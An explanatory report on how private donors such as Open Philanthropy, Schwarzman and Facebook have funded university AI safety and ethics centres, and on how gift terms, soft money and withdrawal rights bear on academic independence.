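# Philanthropic funding of university AI research centres and academic independence

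## What is a donor-funded research centre, and what does academic independence protect?

A donor-funded research centre is a university unit that studies one subject and pays for most of its work with private money. Over the past two decades, Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley, MIT and other universities have opened such centres to study artificial intelligence. Some work on AI safety, which is research on preventing severe harm from AI, including the loss of human control over it. Others work on AI ethics, which is the study of AI's moral and social effects, including its effects on fairness, accountability and privacy. The centres' money has come largely from wealthy individuals and foundations, some of whom hold firm views about where AI is heading.

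People have long asked whether those who fund scholarship also steer it. The question concerns academic independence, which is a university's ability to decide, without direction from a funder, whom it hires, what its scholars study, what they publish and whether a centre continues.

Private giving covers a modest part of what universities spend, and most of it comes from a small share of donors. Donors gave American colleges and universities $79 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *2% of donors supply 89% of college giving* (2026), and gifts cover about a tenth of the average institution's budget. Research depends far more on government. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026) puts American universities' research spending at about $118 billion in fiscal 2024, 55% of it federal money. A single centre can depend on donors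 much more than its university does, and it might not survive the loss of one donor, as the university almost always would.

### Why centres run on soft money

A university department is organised around a discipline. Its staff teach degree students, which brings in tuition or public teaching money for as long as students enrol. That steady income lets a university promise a professor a permanent post. ASBMB's *Understanding faculty salaries*, a guide for biochemists, describes a teaching professor's nine-month salary as "hard" because the institution largely guarantees it. The professor will probably have to find the summer salary and the wages of research staff elsewhere.

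A research centre brings together people from several disciplines to work on a problem. It often has few or no students, so it has little income of its own. It relies on soft money, which is temporary outside funding, to pay salaries. Physics Today's *Senior Scientists on Soft Money Feel Pinch of Tight US Research Budgets* reported that senior physicists on soft money usually have no teaching duties, are paid from grants, and risk losing their jobs when grant funding slows.

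In Britain, too, about 66% of research staff are on fixed-term contracts, according to UCU's *New report exposes 'gig-economy' reality of prestigious university research departments* (2024). Varsity's *Two thirds of Cambridge researchers employed on ‘precarious’ temporary contracts* reports that the share at Cambridge is over 69%, and that 13% have contracts of a year or less. Both sets of figures come from a trade union with an obvious interest, but the union took them from the universities' own records and replies to information requests. Flecker (2005) points out in *Short shrift for short-termism* that research staff are paid through their university but not from its own funds.

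It is reasonable for a university to match contracts to the length of a gift, because a professor who arrives at 35 may stay for thirty years and a five-year gift covers only a sixth of that. The director of a centre is often a tenured professor who can return to a department, but the junior researchers and administrators have contracts that end when the gift does, so they have more reason to fear displeasing the funder.

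### Gifts, grants, contracts and overheads

A gift is money that a donor gives without buying anything. Donor and university usually sign a gift agreement, a written contract that sets the purpose, the payments and the conditions. A gift is restricted if the university may spend it only on the purpose in the agreement, so a gift to found a centre is restricted almost by definition. A foundation grant typically follows an application with a budget, runs for a few years and requires progress reports. Sponsored research is closer to a purchase, because the university owes the payer specified work or rights in the results.

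These labels overlap. The University of California classifies private money by its terms, according to a policy summary that its faculty senate chair sent to the Regents, the university's governing board (Oakley, 2007). The university should class money as a grant rather than a gift if the donor can revoke it or attaches special contractual requirements or conditions that direct the research. Readers can therefore learn little about a donor's control from a press release that calls the money a "gift".

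Once a gift has been paid, an American donor often has little legal power to enforce its restrictions. *Report Finds Little Recourse for Donors* (Moody, 2026) describes the Philanthropy Roundtable's review of ten years of American court rulings. The Roundtable is a nonprofit that wants new laws to strengthen donors' position. Often only a state's attorney general can sue over a broken gift agreement. One donor gave Dartmouth College $1.8 million to maintain its golf course. Years later Dartmouth closed the course and redirected the rest of the money, and the donor's estate had no standing to sue. Donors' remaining power lies in future payments, which a centre on soft money always needs.

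Overheads are the share of an award that a university keeps for running costs such as buildings, electricity, libraries and payroll. American universities negotiate their rates with the federal government, generally between 30% and 70%, and add the charge to a project's direct costs, excluding some items such as equipment. At a 50% rate, a project with $1 million of eligible salaries and supplies brings in $1.5 million, so overheads make up a third of the total. Four federal agencies tried to cap the rate at 15% in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress had blocked them by January 2026.

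Foundations set their own rules on overheads. If one pays 15% on the same project, the university receives $150,000 for overheads instead of the $500,000 the government would have paid, and has to find the difference elsewhere. The real gap is usually smaller, because foundations often accept as direct costs some items that the government counts as overheads, according to UC Davis' *Understanding Indirect (Facilities and Administration) Costs and Addressing Common Myths*. Still, the AAU, an association of leading research universities, reports that universities failed to recover $7.06 billion of overheads across all their research in fiscal 2024. Because of such shortfalls, an administrator can have reason to see even a well-funded centre as a cost.

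### What five million dollars buys

An endowment is money that a university invests and keeps, spending a small share each year. Take a donor with $5 million. At a payout of 4.5%, the endowment yields

$5,000,000 × 0.045 = $225,000 a year

and goes on doing so indefinitely, provided that the investments earn the payout plus inflation over the long run. If the centre instead spends the $5 million over five years, it has $1 million a year and then nothing.

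The 4.5% rate is a little cautious. The 657 American institutions in the NACUBO-Commonfund endowment survey spent 4.9% on average in fiscal 2025. At that rate, the yearly sum would be $245,000. In Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices FY 2025* (2026), 45% of 195 institutions had a target of exactly 5%. They apply the rate to a moving average of the endowment's value, so one bad year on the markets does not force a severe budget cut.

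Either way, the endowment pays for perhaps one professor and some help. A million dollars a year pays for a team of about six, which a donor who thinks the problem is urgent will prefer. Endowing that team at a 4.5% payout would take about $22 million. The choice matters for independence because the donor of an endowment can no longer stop paying, while a team funded for five years must ask a funder for more money before year six.

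### Jane Stanford, Edward Ross and the professors' reply

The classic American case of a donor removing a scholar dates from 1900. Jane and Leland Stanford had founded Stanford University in 1885, and Jane managed it after Leland's death. Edward Ross, an economist there, campaigned for the Democratic presidential candidate William Jennings Bryan and protested against the labour policies of the railroad business behind the Stanford fortune. He also attacked Asian immigration in openly racist terms, warning of white "race suicide". Jane Stanford wrote angrily to the university's president, David Starr Jordan, that Ross was teaching violence, contrary to the university's Founding Grant. Jordan had supported Ross until then, but the university dismissed him, and eight of his colleagues resigned in protest.

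Accounts differ on which of her objections mattered most. Calhoun (2009), in *Academic Freedom*, presents a benefactor getting rid of critics of the railroad. Taylor and Somers (2021), in *Controversial and Contradictory*, think the racist rhetoric was probably decisive, though they list economic reform as a second quarrel. Many people today would share her objection to the speech, which makes Ross an awkward symbol of academic freedom. The case matters whatever his merits, because a founder's displeasure settled whether an economist kept his job. This was possible because professors then worked "at will", like most other employees, under trustees who, as Calhoun explains, saw themselves much as a company's owners would.

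Donor influence is seldom easy to see. At the University of Chicago, the economist Edward Bemis criticised the local gas trust and supported the Pullman railway strike. The university's president, William Rainey Harper, complained that he was hardly safe in any of the city's clubs, and dismissed Bemis in 1895. Taylor and Somers record rumours that Bemis had angered donors and that he was incompetent. Harper may have acted without any donor asking him to.

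Conflicts like these helped lead professors to found the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) in January 1915. It received 30 complaints in its first year. Its 1915 Declaration of Principles called for tenure, and for written notice and a hearing when a university wanted to dismiss someone. It also said that a university that restricted its professors' freedom of thought and expression was a "proprietary institution" and should describe itself as one when it appealed for funds.

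This rested on an unusual view of employment. Fish's *Versions of Academic Freedom* quotes the Declaration's view that professors owe their first duty to the public and to the judgment of their profession, and that the university paying their salary has authority only over "certain external conditions" of their work. Arthur Lovejoy, one of the Declaration's main authors, conceded in 1930 that this might look peculiar, since it denies those who provide the funds any right to control what professors teach. The New York Times mocked academic freedom as a right to make a fool of oneself and stay on the payroll.

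### When a scholar's freedom meets a university's autonomy

Alexander and Alexander, in *Academic Freedom*, distinguish two kinds of autonomy that both go by that name. The first is scholars' right to research, teach and publish without being punished for it. The second is the institution's right to govern itself. Justice Felix Frankfurter was describing the second in a 1957 Supreme Court opinion that listed the "four essential freedoms" of a university, which are to decide on academic grounds who may teach, what may be taught, how it is taught, and who may be admitted. The two kinds usually occur together, because a university that can resist outside pressure can protect its scholars from it.

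A scholar's freedom to accept funding and a university's independence from funders conflict when a scholar wants money that colleagues oppose. The University of California argued for years about tobacco money. In 2003 faculty at its San Francisco campus voted to refuse it. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine there, told UCSF (2003) that the vote stopped the industry from co-opting the university without taking away anyone's right to pursue knowledge and publish. But two years later the faculty assembly of the whole university resolved that scholars must be free to take support from any source that university policy allows, and that no unit may turn down an award because of its source, according to the text reproduced in University of California's *Tobacco*. When some of the Regents proposed a ban on tobacco money for tobacco-related research, the assembly opposed it by 43 votes to 4,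 according to California Healthline's *Faculty at University of California Oppose Ban on Tobacco Funds*.

Supporters of a ban could point to a 2006 federal ruling in which Judge Gladys Kessler found that tobacco companies had used sponsored research to deceive the public. She cited a company memo that described the work of James Enstrom, a cancer researcher at the university's Los Angeles campus, as "clearly litigation oriented". Enstrom told Inside Higher Ed that he had done nothing wrong and that his inclusion in the ruling was "completely bogus". An official of the American Cancer Society, which had supplied his data, said, "I don't know that he was corrupted, but he was used."

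The historian Allan Brandt, who had testified for the government in that trial, made the general argument in the AAUP's *A Not-So-Slippery Slope*. Brandt wrote that even sound research can make a funder look respectable, and that the decision cannot be left to one researcher because everyone's reputation is at stake. The AAUP itself had taken the other side, arguing that no university can draw a principled line between degrees of corporate wrongdoing, and that one that tries will face demands for further bans.

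Brandt seems right that a university's name is common property. The opponents' worry is also real, because a majority that can veto a funder can also veto a line of research when money is scarce. It is unclear how often that happens. A faculty working group, whose answers Oakley forwarded to the Regents, knew of no research that a ban on tobacco funding elsewhere had prevented, but said it would need surveys to find such cases. In September 2007 the University of California Regents adopted a compromise, *Regent Policy 2309* (2007), under which each proposal to a tobacco funder is reviewed by a campus committee and needs the chancellor's approval.

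The same papers describe a smaller but more instructive case, in which an investigator at the San Diego campus held a grant from the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity. When the grant came up for renewal in 2002, administrators noticed a condition that barred other faculty from taking tobacco money. Almost everyone on campus approved of the charity's cause, but the condition applied to people who had never agreed to it. The university declined the funds, and the campus senate resolved that a scholar who accepted such a condition on colleagues' behalf would violate their academic freedom.

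### Four decisions

Independence is too broad to test all at once, and Frankfurter's list fits research centres badly because many of them admit no students. It is easier to separate four decisions that a funder might want to influence.

1. Who is hired. The gift agreement and the membership of the selection committee show whether a donor had a formal say, which was the central complaint about the Charles Koch Foundation's agreements with American universities.

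2. What is studied. Sometimes a donor writes the content into the terms: BB&T, a bank holding company, paid for ethics courses on condition that Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* was required reading, and Florida State University accepted, as Fish recounts. More often a donor looks for scholars who already study the favoured subject and pays them to do more of it. This is selection, and a field can shift a long way through it without anyone changing their mind. Self-censorship, where scholars hold back work for fear of losing money, is harder still to detect, because it leaves no document behind.

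3. What is published. A contract can give the funder control over this. The University of California normally refuses research money if the sponsor would own the results, have the final decision on publication or impose an unreasonably long delay.

4. Whether the centre continues. A donor can end a centre by not renewing a grant, and a university can close one itself, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Motive is the difficulty: a donor who lets a grant lapse may dislike the findings or may have moved on to another cause, and the centre's accounts will look the same in both cases. Letters, minutes and the donor's other grants from the same period are better evidence.

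## Who has paid for university AI safety and AI ethics centres, and how much?

Two donors have given most of the known money at seven prominent university centres. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has awarded about $140 million since 2016 to centres at Oxford, Berkeley and Georgetown. Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, has given MIT and Oxford roughly four times as much. But his gifts created a college of computing at MIT and a centre for all of Oxford's humanities, and AI ethics is one subject among many in both.

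| Centre | University | Main donors | Sum | Years of funding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School; Open Philanthropy | £2.5m; $20.4m | 2006–2014; mostly 2017–2021 | Closed April 2024 |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Oxford | Stephen Schwarzman | £185m for the whole humanities centre | From 2019 | Open |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | Templeton World Charity Foundation; Future of Life Institute; Carl Feinberg | $4.4m; $1m; a "multi-million-dollar" endowment | From 2012 | Open |
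| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, with partners | Leverhulme Trust | £10m, shared with partner universities | 2016–2026 | Open and seeking donors |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $17.7m | 2016–2026 | Last large grant ran to January 2026 |
| Schwarzman College of Computing | MIT | Stephen Schwarzman | $350m for the whole college | Given by 2019 | Open |
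| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Georgetown | Open Philanthropy | $102m | 2019–2025 | Open |

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied threats to humanity's long-term survival, including AI. Its first patron was James Martin, a writer and consultant on computing. He gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of FHI's founder, Nick Bostrom. The money founded a school at Oxford for research on this century's problems, and FHI was a small part of it. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, lists £1.3 million from the school by 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014, together less than 4% of Martin's gift. Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his history is not unbiased, but it is the fullest account of the institute's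 income.

Sandberg estimates that 60% of that income up to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether insurers' shared risk models could all fail at once. These percentages fit the roughly £4.2 million that Sandberg itemises for the three sources, so they seem to omit other money in the same history. That money includes European Union funding for an early project on human enhancement, and $1.8 million that FHI's researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies.

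FHI's income rose sharply after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that is smarter than people, became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) soon became the largest funder. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it chose risks from advanced AI as one of its areas of work. Its first large grant to FHI was £1.6 million for general support, which FHI planned to use mainly to build up reserves and hire people, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling $20.4 million.

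In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended awards to FHI of up to £13.4 million over three years. It had committed only $12.25 million when it wrote about them, and the rest depended on successful hiring. Sandberg reports that a large part of the money went unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later froze it.

### Founding grants at Berkeley and Georgetown

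Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to found the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI works on making AI systems pursue what people value, and is led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the field's most widely used textbooks. Open Philanthropy wanted AI safety to become an established academic field, and had the impression that successful attempts to build fields very often involved new academic centres. It also considered Russell more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of. It gave a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with the funder's technical advisers.

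Another $200,000 followed in 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The renewal in January 2021 provided $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The three grants total $17.7 million. Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, publishes many of the same grants as Open Philanthropy, so adding the two databases together counts those grants twice.

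In 2025 the same funder also supported individual labs and projects at Berkeley. It gave $775,000 to the lab of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original investigators, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Jacob Steinhardt's lab received $2.6 million for computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $3.4 million for a "cyberoffense benchmark". These three awards total $6.8 million, more than CHAI's founding grant. When grants like these end, a professor has to shrink a project, but the university doesn't have to close a centre.

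Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, received far more. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists $55 million over five years to launch it in 2019. Open Philanthropy then added $8 million for general support, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists another $38.92 million, for a total of about $102 million. In its announcement, CSET put the latest increase at $42 million and the total for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

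In the grant-maker's launch announcement, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, Muehlhauser (2019) presented CSET as a source of policy analysis on security and new technologies. Open Philanthropy's later post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, ties the grants more closely to AI. It lists CSET among grantees that could give governments better advice on matters likely to affect how "transformative AI" turns out, such as technological competition between great powers. But CSET's *2025 Annual Report* describes a broader range of work, including research on biotechnology, semiconductor supply chains, Chinese military contracts and the cybersecurity workforce, so counting the whole $102 million as AI safety money would be an overstatement.

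### Schwarzman's college and humanities building

Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) reported that the American billionaire Stephen Schwarzman's gift was for a humanities research centre that would house, among other things, a new Institute for Ethics in AI. Other press coverage made AI ethics at Oxford look much better funded than it is. ITPro's *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research* and Express & Star's *American billionaire gives Oxford University £150m for AI ethics centre* (2019) both attributed the full sum to AI ethics in their headlines. Schwarzman's gifts to the centre have since grown to £185 million, the largest in Oxford's history, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI, which has now moved into the building.

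The institute's budget is far smaller than £185 million. The institute is one occupant of a building that brings all of Oxford's humanities subjects together for the first time. The distinction matters for independence because a donor cannot easily take back a finished building, whereas whoever pays the philosophers' salaries has more opportunity to influence the institute's work from year to year.

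Schwarzman, who did not study at Oxford, said he gave the money because AI would be the fourth revolution, the Express & Star reported. He had already given MIT $350 million for a centre for computing and AI, according to ITPro. This became the Schwarzman College of Computing, which teaches computer science generally, so the sum is an even worse measure of MIT's spending on AI ethics.

### Cambridge's many donors

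Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has had more varied and less secure funding. It studies threats that could end civilisation, from engineered diseases to AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, paid to establish it. He was also one of three people who guided its acting manager, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, so one of CSER's first donors helped run it.

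The first large research grant with a published sum came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which draws on the fortune of the investor John Templeton. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the sum as $2,744,668 for the three years to September 2018, or about $915,000 a year. The grant helped CSER grow from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, but CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) warned that the centre's overall funding would end in September 2018 unless it found more. Most of its grants also did not allow it to hire administrative or fundraising staff.

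CSER found the money to continue. Its *Fundraising Success* announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, with matching money from other donors for 2019 to 2024. It thanked ten funders by name, including the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Grantham Foundation, which works on the environment, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These are not necessarily ten separate sources of money, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away much of Tallinn's. Templeton World Charity Foundation also gave a second, smaller grant, which its *A Science of Global Risk* lists as $1,606,435 for the three years to November 2022, about 40% less a year than before. Templeton's motives are unclear, because it files both grants under "Other Charitable Purposes" and notes that opinions on the grant pages do not necessarily reflect its views.

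More recently, CSER has tried to become permanent. Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur, endowed a professorship there after getting to know the centre through his friend Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded it. Feinberg said in the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* that he supports theoretical physics to advance civilisation and CSER to help preserve it. The university describes the endowment only as "multi-million-dollar". Even $5 million would permanently pay for only a professor and some help, not the full-time team of fourteen mentioned in CSER's *About us*.

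The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which grew out of CSER, had one large funder from the start. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that supports research across the disciplines, gave £10 million for work on the opportunities and dangers of AI. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the centre as a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The philosopher Huw Price, CFI's academic director at the time, describes the grant as ten years of core funding (Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*), which works out at £1 million a year for the four universities together.

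CFI opened in October 2016, so on that timetable its core grant ended in October 2026. The centre is still open and is seeking partnerships with philanthropists and companies, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Both CFI and CSER belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which runs master's and doctoral programmes. Students could connect the two centres to the university's ordinary income, a connection that most centres on temporary funding lack.

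### How dependent is a centre on its largest donor?

A natural measure is the largest donor's share of all the money a centre has received. For CHAI, EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists about $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's share is then

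17.1 ÷ (17.1 + 0.78 + 0.12) = 95%.

But the EA Forum is a website of the effective altruism movement, and its list contains only donors close to it. In 2016 Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Including these grants lowers the share to 85%, though they supported Russell's own research and students and arguably do not belong in the sum. Neither figure includes the salaries that Berkeley pays the professors.

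CSET's *Funding Policy* gives only ranges for donations. It lists Open Philanthropy alone above $10 million, six donors between $1 million and $10 million, and 23 below $1 million. If the other 29 donors all gave the minimum for their bands, they contributed about $8 million and Open Philanthropy's share of the total is 93%. If they all gave the maximum, they contributed about $66 million and its share is 61%. The true share is probably nearer 93%. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, is in the $1 million to $10 million band, and Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a single grant of $2 million.

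FHI falls in a similar range. Open Philanthropy's $20.4 million is about two thirds of FHI's documented lifetime awards, which total roughly $31 million at $1.50 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro. The share can't be reliably calculated for CSER because no amounts have been published for the Isaac Newton Trust's grant or Feinberg's endowment.

A donor's high share of a centre's income shows how much of the centre's work would be at risk if the donor left, but not whether the donor ever used that position to ask for anything. A donor with a low share can still be important. The Future of Life Institute's $1 million was a modest part of CSER's income, but it paid for a five-year post for the centre's director, and the institute's *University of Cambridge* includes the statement that CSER could not have recruited a director without the money. The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in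 July 2023, and S.M. Amadae, a political scientist, has since succeeded him.

It also matters whether anyone else would pay. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI came to $1.1 million a year, and Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon, and it understood that Russell would not announce the centre without such money. CHAI's existence therefore depended on this grant, even though the grant was less than the centre could spend.

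These shares are also calculated separately for each centre, although Open Philanthropy was the largest funder at three of them. A researcher at CHAI who fell out with Open Philanthropy and looked for work at FHI would have found the same funder there. Even if Open Philanthropy never uses it, this gives it a kind of power over the field that is not visible in any single centre's accounts.

A centre's dependence on a donor can also change quickly. CSET's list of donors for 2025 does not include Open Philanthropy. The only donors of $1 million or more were Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Craig Falls, an individual. CSET had not necessarily lost its main supporter, because the list covers only gifts made that year, and money promised in 2021 may still have been paying salaries. But CSET now receives money from Google.org, and less than $100,000 each from Apple and the chip maker Nvidia,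 while it advises governments on the technology these companies sell.

### Public money

The federal government, the main funder of American university research, has paid for very little at these centres. CSET lists the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, among donors of $15,000 to $199,999, so Open Philanthropy gave at least 500 times as much. The gap between federal and philanthropic funding must be smaller across the whole field, because public agencies often support individual professors. DARPA's $280,000, for example, went to Russell's group and would not appear in a list of gifts to CHAI.

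The centres also sought public money. Early on, CSER submitted a proposal called "A New Science of Existential Risk" to the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research. The council ranked it highly but rejected it in the final round. Russell applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the NSF's decision, which was months away and quite likely to be a rejection.

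According to Sandberg, academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and FHI began with none of these. This explanation fits what happened later. Private donors took the early risk of funding FHI, and the European Research Council gave it €2 million for work on uncertainty and precaution once it was well known and less risky to fund.

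People at the centres also argue that private money gave them more freedom. FHI's first major project was the European Union's study of human enhancement, and Sandberg recalls producing what the contract required while protecting time for the questions the researchers cared about more. At Georgetown, CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, praised Open Philanthropy's funding model for letting researchers pursue the most important topics without being "wedded to short-term project deliverables". Both men were speaking of donors who had funded their institutions, and Murdick was announcing a new grant. But general support does leave more to a director's judgment than a contract for named reports.

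In Britain, public money for AI research is growing, though mainly for purposes other than AI safety and ethics. UKRI, the national research funder, is starting two AI laboratories with around £8 million each. It planned to decide on further funding after an assessment in autumn 2026. The initial total of around £16 million is more than Leverhulme gave CFI and its partners for a decade. One laboratory, BOLD, aims to find new ways of building AI that are more efficient, more open and better aligned with human needs. This overlaps with AI safety, but the laboratories' main task is to develop AI and give Britain its own AI capability.

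## What can a donor write into a gift agreement?

A gift agreement can set what the money is for, who spends it, how much the public may know and how easily the donor can withdraw. The ability to withdraw gives a donor who provides most of a centre's funding power over it. Universities publish few gift agreements. The best evidence on AI centres comes from funders' own descriptions of their grants, and from a contract between Facebook and the Technical University of Munich (TUM), parts of which reached the press.

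### From first approach to renewal

A large gift often starts with a conversation between a donor and the academic who would run the centre. Open Philanthropy had talked with Stuart Russell several times about supporting his work. After Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for 2016, they began discussing a new centre at Berkeley.

A centre's future director is best placed to see how a condition would affect the research, but usually wants the gift badly by the time the university's fundraisers and lawyers start drafting. That is a good reason for somebody else to review the terms. A committee or senior officer typically considers where the money comes from and whether the terms fit the university's rules. An officer then signs for the university, which is the legal recipient.

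The donor pays all at once or in instalments, and the centre reports on its spending and progress. About a year before the money runs out, the centre asks for more. This negotiation is harder for the university than the first, when refusing bad terms only meant not opening the centre, because it now has staff whose contracts are about to end.

| Clause | What the donor gains | What the university keeps |
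|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Money goes only to the agreed subject | Choice of questions, methods and conclusions within the subject, if the wording is broad |
| Named director | Confidence in the person spending the money, and sometimes a veto over a successor | Free choice of the next director, unless the donor must approve |
| Advisory board | An early view of the centre's plans and a chance to comment | The final decision, if the board only advises |
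| Staged payment | Less money at risk if the centre starts slowly or badly | Whatever has already arrived |
| Right to stop | A way out, with or without giving a reason | Past payments, and time to adjust if the donor must give notice |
| Naming | Public credit that can outlast the payments | Control of the work, and of the name too if the agreement allows its removal |
| Confidentiality | Protection from criticism and from other universities asking for the same terms | Privacy for itself, but no easy way to prove its independence |

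The wording of a clause matters more than its type. Open Philanthropy described CHAI's purpose loosely, with a list of topics on which the centre "may" focus. The topics included teaching machines human values from text and video, and handling terms that people only partly define, such as "health". A researcher could work on AI safety without studying any of the listed topics, but a professor who wanted to study police use of facial recognition, for example, would probably have needed other funding.

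A clause naming the director doesn't constrain a university when it signs, since both sides already agree on the person. It starts to matter when the director leaves or falls out with one of them. Advisory boards also vary in their influence. Even a board with no formal power can be hard to ignore if one of its members decides on next year's payment, and critics of the Koch Foundation's agreements complained that donor representatives had a say in hiring.

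### Facebook's agreement with Munich

In January 2019 Facebook announced an "initial" $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at TUM. The institute would study questions such as safety, privacy, fairness and transparency, and the company would offer "an industry perspective on academic research proposals" (Facebook, 2019). The announcement named Christoph Lütge, who already held a chair in business ethics at the university, as the institute's leader. Facebook had a more direct interest in the findings than a foundation like Leverhulme would, because its own products raised the questions the institute would study.

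TUM announced that Facebook's support came "without further specifications". Lütge said in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) that there were "clear statements" on paper that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked. He added that no Facebook employee would sit on the institute's advisory board and that the institute was looking for other backers.

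In January 2019, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked how TUM would protect the institute's independence. The state's science ministry replied that Facebook had set no requirements and that influence by the company was out of the question (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019). In July, Osgyan asked for the wording of the contract, which the ministry did not have (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). The ministry still repeated that the institute was completely independent, relying on what TUM had told it, and pointed to the university's codes of conduct for fundraising and research.

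Two governments faced formal questions about the contract, and neither could describe its terms. The federal government knew even less than the other. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019), it told members of the Left party that it had no details of the agreement and that protecting academic freedom was the university's job.

Christian Kreiß, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences, described some of the contract's terms in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. On his account, Facebook was paying in stages and could stop at any time after the first payment. The contract also required Lütge to head the institute, and the university needed Facebook's written approval to appoint anyone else. The two parties kept the full text confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether other clauses soften these terms, for instance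 by requiring Facebook to honour existing staff contracts.

Kreiß's account and the university's assurances can be partly reconciled, because a contract can leave every research topic open and still let the donor approve the director and stop paying. "Without further specifications" may therefore fairly describe the research terms. The ministry's broader claim, that any influence by Facebook was excluded, is hard to reconcile with a veto over the director, because a director affects an institute's work more than almost any rule about topics.

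The veto could also protect a director whom the university wanted to replace. In 2021 the Bavarian cabinet removed Lütge from the state's ethics council after he publicly criticised COVID lockdowns. If the university had also wanted to replace him at the institute, it would have needed Facebook's consent under the terms Kreiß described. A scholar's protection should not depend on whether a company likes him, even if some defenders of academic freedom might welcome the result in this case.

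Another German contract had a more explicit condition on payment. The Free University of Berlin took Chinese money for a professorship to set up a Chinese teacher training programme, and the Chinese side could reduce or halt funding if any part of the programme broke Chinese law, EducationWorld reported. Critics feared the clause would affect teaching about Tibet and the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Staff could infer from it roughly which subjects might put the funding at risk. The Munich clause, as Kreiß described it, was better because it singled out no subject, but Facebook could withdraw for any reason, so no subject was protected.

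Much of the German criticism was about reputation more than control. Kreiß accused the university of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing department, and the journalist Chris Köver called the gift a fairly cheap image campaign. Lütge accepted that Facebook might gain in reputation and saw nothing wrong with that if the research made algorithms fairer or safer. He also told Times Higher Education that Facebook could not just hand over money and ignore the findings. But nothing in his statement or the terms that became public gave the institute a way to make the company act on those findings.

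### How a right to stop can change behaviour

Suppose a donor promises $7.5 million in five equal yearly instalments and may stop after any of them. Suppose also that each year there is a 90% chance that the donor continues. These are invented odds, and Facebook's intentions may have been much firmer. The first instalment is certain, the second has a probability of 0.9, the third 0.9 × 0.9, and so on. The university can expect

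1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 ≈ 4.1 instalments,

or about $6.1 million. It has only a 66% chance of receiving all five.

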